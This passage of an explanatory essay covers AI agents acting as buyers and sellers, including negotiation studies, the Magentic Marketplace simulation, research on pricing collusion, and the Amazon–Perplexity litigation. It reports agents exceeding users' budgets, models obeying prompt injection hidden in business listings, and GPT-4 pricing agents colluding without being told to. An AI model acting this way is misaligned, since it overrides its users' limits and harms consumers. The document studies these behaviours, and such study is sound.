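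Some agents also broke their users' instructions by exceeding the budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 12 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent and GPT-4.1 in about 2 per cent. Some buyers' agents with a generous budget revealed it when the seller's agent asked, and several models then sometimes paid more than the retail price. Across all the models, the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest, or about $90 on a $1,000 laptop. A user could reduce this risk by giving the agent a limit below the most she is willing to pay.

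The simulation can't show whether people would notice a worse deal, but it would be hard for them to notice. Someone who pays $30,600 for a car doesn't know that a better agent would have got it for $30,000. She could have two agents from different suppliers negotiate for the same car and compare the results, but sellers might refuse to negotiate twice.

How well an agent bargains depends on its instructions as well as its model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with one another. Agents with warm instructions reached more agreements, while those with dominant instructions tended to claim more of the value. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore have an advantage even if everyone used the same model.

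### When fast offers beat good ones

An AI agent also has to decide whom to bargain with. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. Given a request such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, a customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents and chose an offer. The customers, businesses and prices were artificial.

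The researchers scored each purchase by what it was worth to the customer minus the price. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If a suitable meal was worth $24 to a customer and cost $12, she gained $12. If she required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost the $12 she paid.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than always choosing the cheapest place with the right menu. This supports Rothschild's argument that agents can learn through conversation what a website leaves out.

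More choice made the results worse, however. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models also contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

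All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. GPT-4.1 did so least, but in the contractor market it still chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The paper reports that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1's figures give a ratio of only 4.5.

A customer loses nothing by accepting the first offer if the later ones are no better, but if many agents did this, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting prices. Whoever ran the market would also gain authority, because delaying one seller's messages by a second could decide who made the sale. A customer might avoid the problem by telling her agent to wait for three offers, so it may be easier to fix than a platform's hold on its users.

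Businesses could also try to manipulate the agents. Some invented awards or happy customers, and others used prompt injection, hiding commands in their descriptions that told agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulative business. As with negotiation, people with weaker agents would probably lose the most.

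### How agents could collude

Agents that set prices could also keep them high for everyone, even without exchanging messages. In the earlier example of two landlords, one who cut his rent alone earned $1,300 more a month, but if both cut, each earned $4,700 less. Suppose rents could change daily and the other landlord's agent matched the cut the next day. The first landlord would gain about $43 on the first day, then lose about $157 a day until both raised their rents again. If each agent predicts that the other will match a cut this quickly, neither has a reason to cut.

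Language models can collude on prices without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level although the instructions didn't mention collusion, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices rose. A shop owner might therefore cause collusion by telling an agent to protect long-term profits.

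There is also evidence from real markets, though it concerns older software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to use pricing software. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from changes in how stations set prices and may have misclassified some stations.

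The RealPage settlement restricts the use of competitors' private data, but the agents in these examples need only public prices. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) instead suggests banning pricing programs that punish rivals for price cuts. Investigators could test for this by feeding a program made-up prices and seeing how it responds. This would be harder with a language model, since a small change in its instructions might change its behaviour.

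Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, consider a rule that would stop programs from reacting directly to rivals' prices. The rule would make retaliation harder, but it could also stop a shop from automatically matching a competitor's discount. Regulators could require firms to keep records of any messages that agents exchange.

A ban on all coordination between agents would also stop drivers' agents from agreeing on a minimum rate, so it would need an exception like the one the European Commission makes for self-employed workers.

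### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

An AI agent can help only if other people's systems let it in. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under US and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers.

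The dispute was about whether Perplexity's AI shopping assistant needed Amazon's permission to use its site or only the shopper's. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if shoppers had given theirs. An appeals court soon put the order on hold and overturned it on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on the issue. It reasoned that users, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon through the assistant, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

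The same court had reached a different result in 2016. Power Ventures, a company that let people combine their social media accounts, kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that this broke the federal law even though the users had agreed. The new ruling gives more weight to the user's role, at least when the agent works like a tool the user directs.

The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but it left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

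Shoppers have gained something from this decision, but not a right to use any agent they like. The decision concerned a temporary order, and Amazon can continue the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its website work with outside agents, so Amazon could still try to detect and block them. Other marketplaces can restrict agents through their terms of use, as eBay did in early 2026 when it prohibited agents that buy things without its permission. They could also charge agents for access, as Cloudflare's service lets website owners do.

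Amazon says that Perplexity's assistant creates security risks. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs". Both could be right. If agents ignored adverts, sellers would have less reason to advertise and might be able to charge less. But Amazon might raise its commission to make up for the lost advertising revenue.

### Whom a delegate works for

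A platform that supplies a shopper's agent has a conflict of interest, because it also earns money from sellers. Suppose two kettles are equally good. One costs $30, and its seller pays the platform $2 in advertising for each sale. The other costs $27, and its seller doesn't advertise. With a 15 per cent commission, the platform earns $6.50 from the first and $4.05 from the second. If its agent recommends the $30 kettle and the shopper buys it, the platform earns $2.45 more and the shopper pays $3 more.

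Amazon supplies its own assistant, Rufus, which Bansal and colleagues count among the agents that help businesses answer customers' questions. This is a reason to check whether Rufus steers people towards more expensive products, though it doesn't show that it does. The supplier of an outside agent has no advertising on the platform to protect, but it could still take commissions from sellers, which would create the same conflict of interest.

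Portability, a legal duty of loyalty and open protocols would each deal with a different part of this problem.

| Remedy | What would change for the kettle buyer | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | She could take her records to another agent | She would have to notice that she was overpaying |
| Duty of loyalty | The supplier would be liable if it chose the $30 kettle to increase its own income | Someone would have to prove why the agent chose it |
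| Open protocols | Her agent could compare offers from many shops | Shops could refuse to deal with it |

Data portability weakens lock-in by making it easier to switch agents. EU data protection law already lets people transfer data they have provided to a company, and regulators interpret this to include records of their activity. The law doesn't cover conclusions the company draws from that data. A shopper who had used an agent for five years could move her purchase history to a new one, but not the old agent's profile of her tastes. The new agent might be able to rebuild most of that profile from her purchase history.

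A duty of loyalty would help people who never notice a problem. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) argue that companies should have to act in the best interests of people who trust them with their data. A similar duty for agents would be like the one a lawyer owes a client. Regulators could test compliance by giving an agent thousands of invented shopping tasks, as in *Magentic Marketplace*, and checking whether its mistakes tended to increase its supplier's income. The duty wouldn't make an agent competent, and one with no conflict of interest could still accept the first offer it received.

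Open protocols are shared technical rules that let agents from different companies work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Google also developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses a digitally signed "mandate" to record what the user has authorised. If a shopper authorised up to $30 for a kettle, a shop could check the mandate before accepting the order. This could reduce the fraud risk that platforms cite as a reason for excluding agents.

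Platforms can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, or charge for its access. Perplexity avoided this by leaving its assistant unlabelled. Open protocols would therefore give shoppers more leverage if the law also required large platforms to accept agents that identify themselves, except those that cause fraud, leak data or overload the site.
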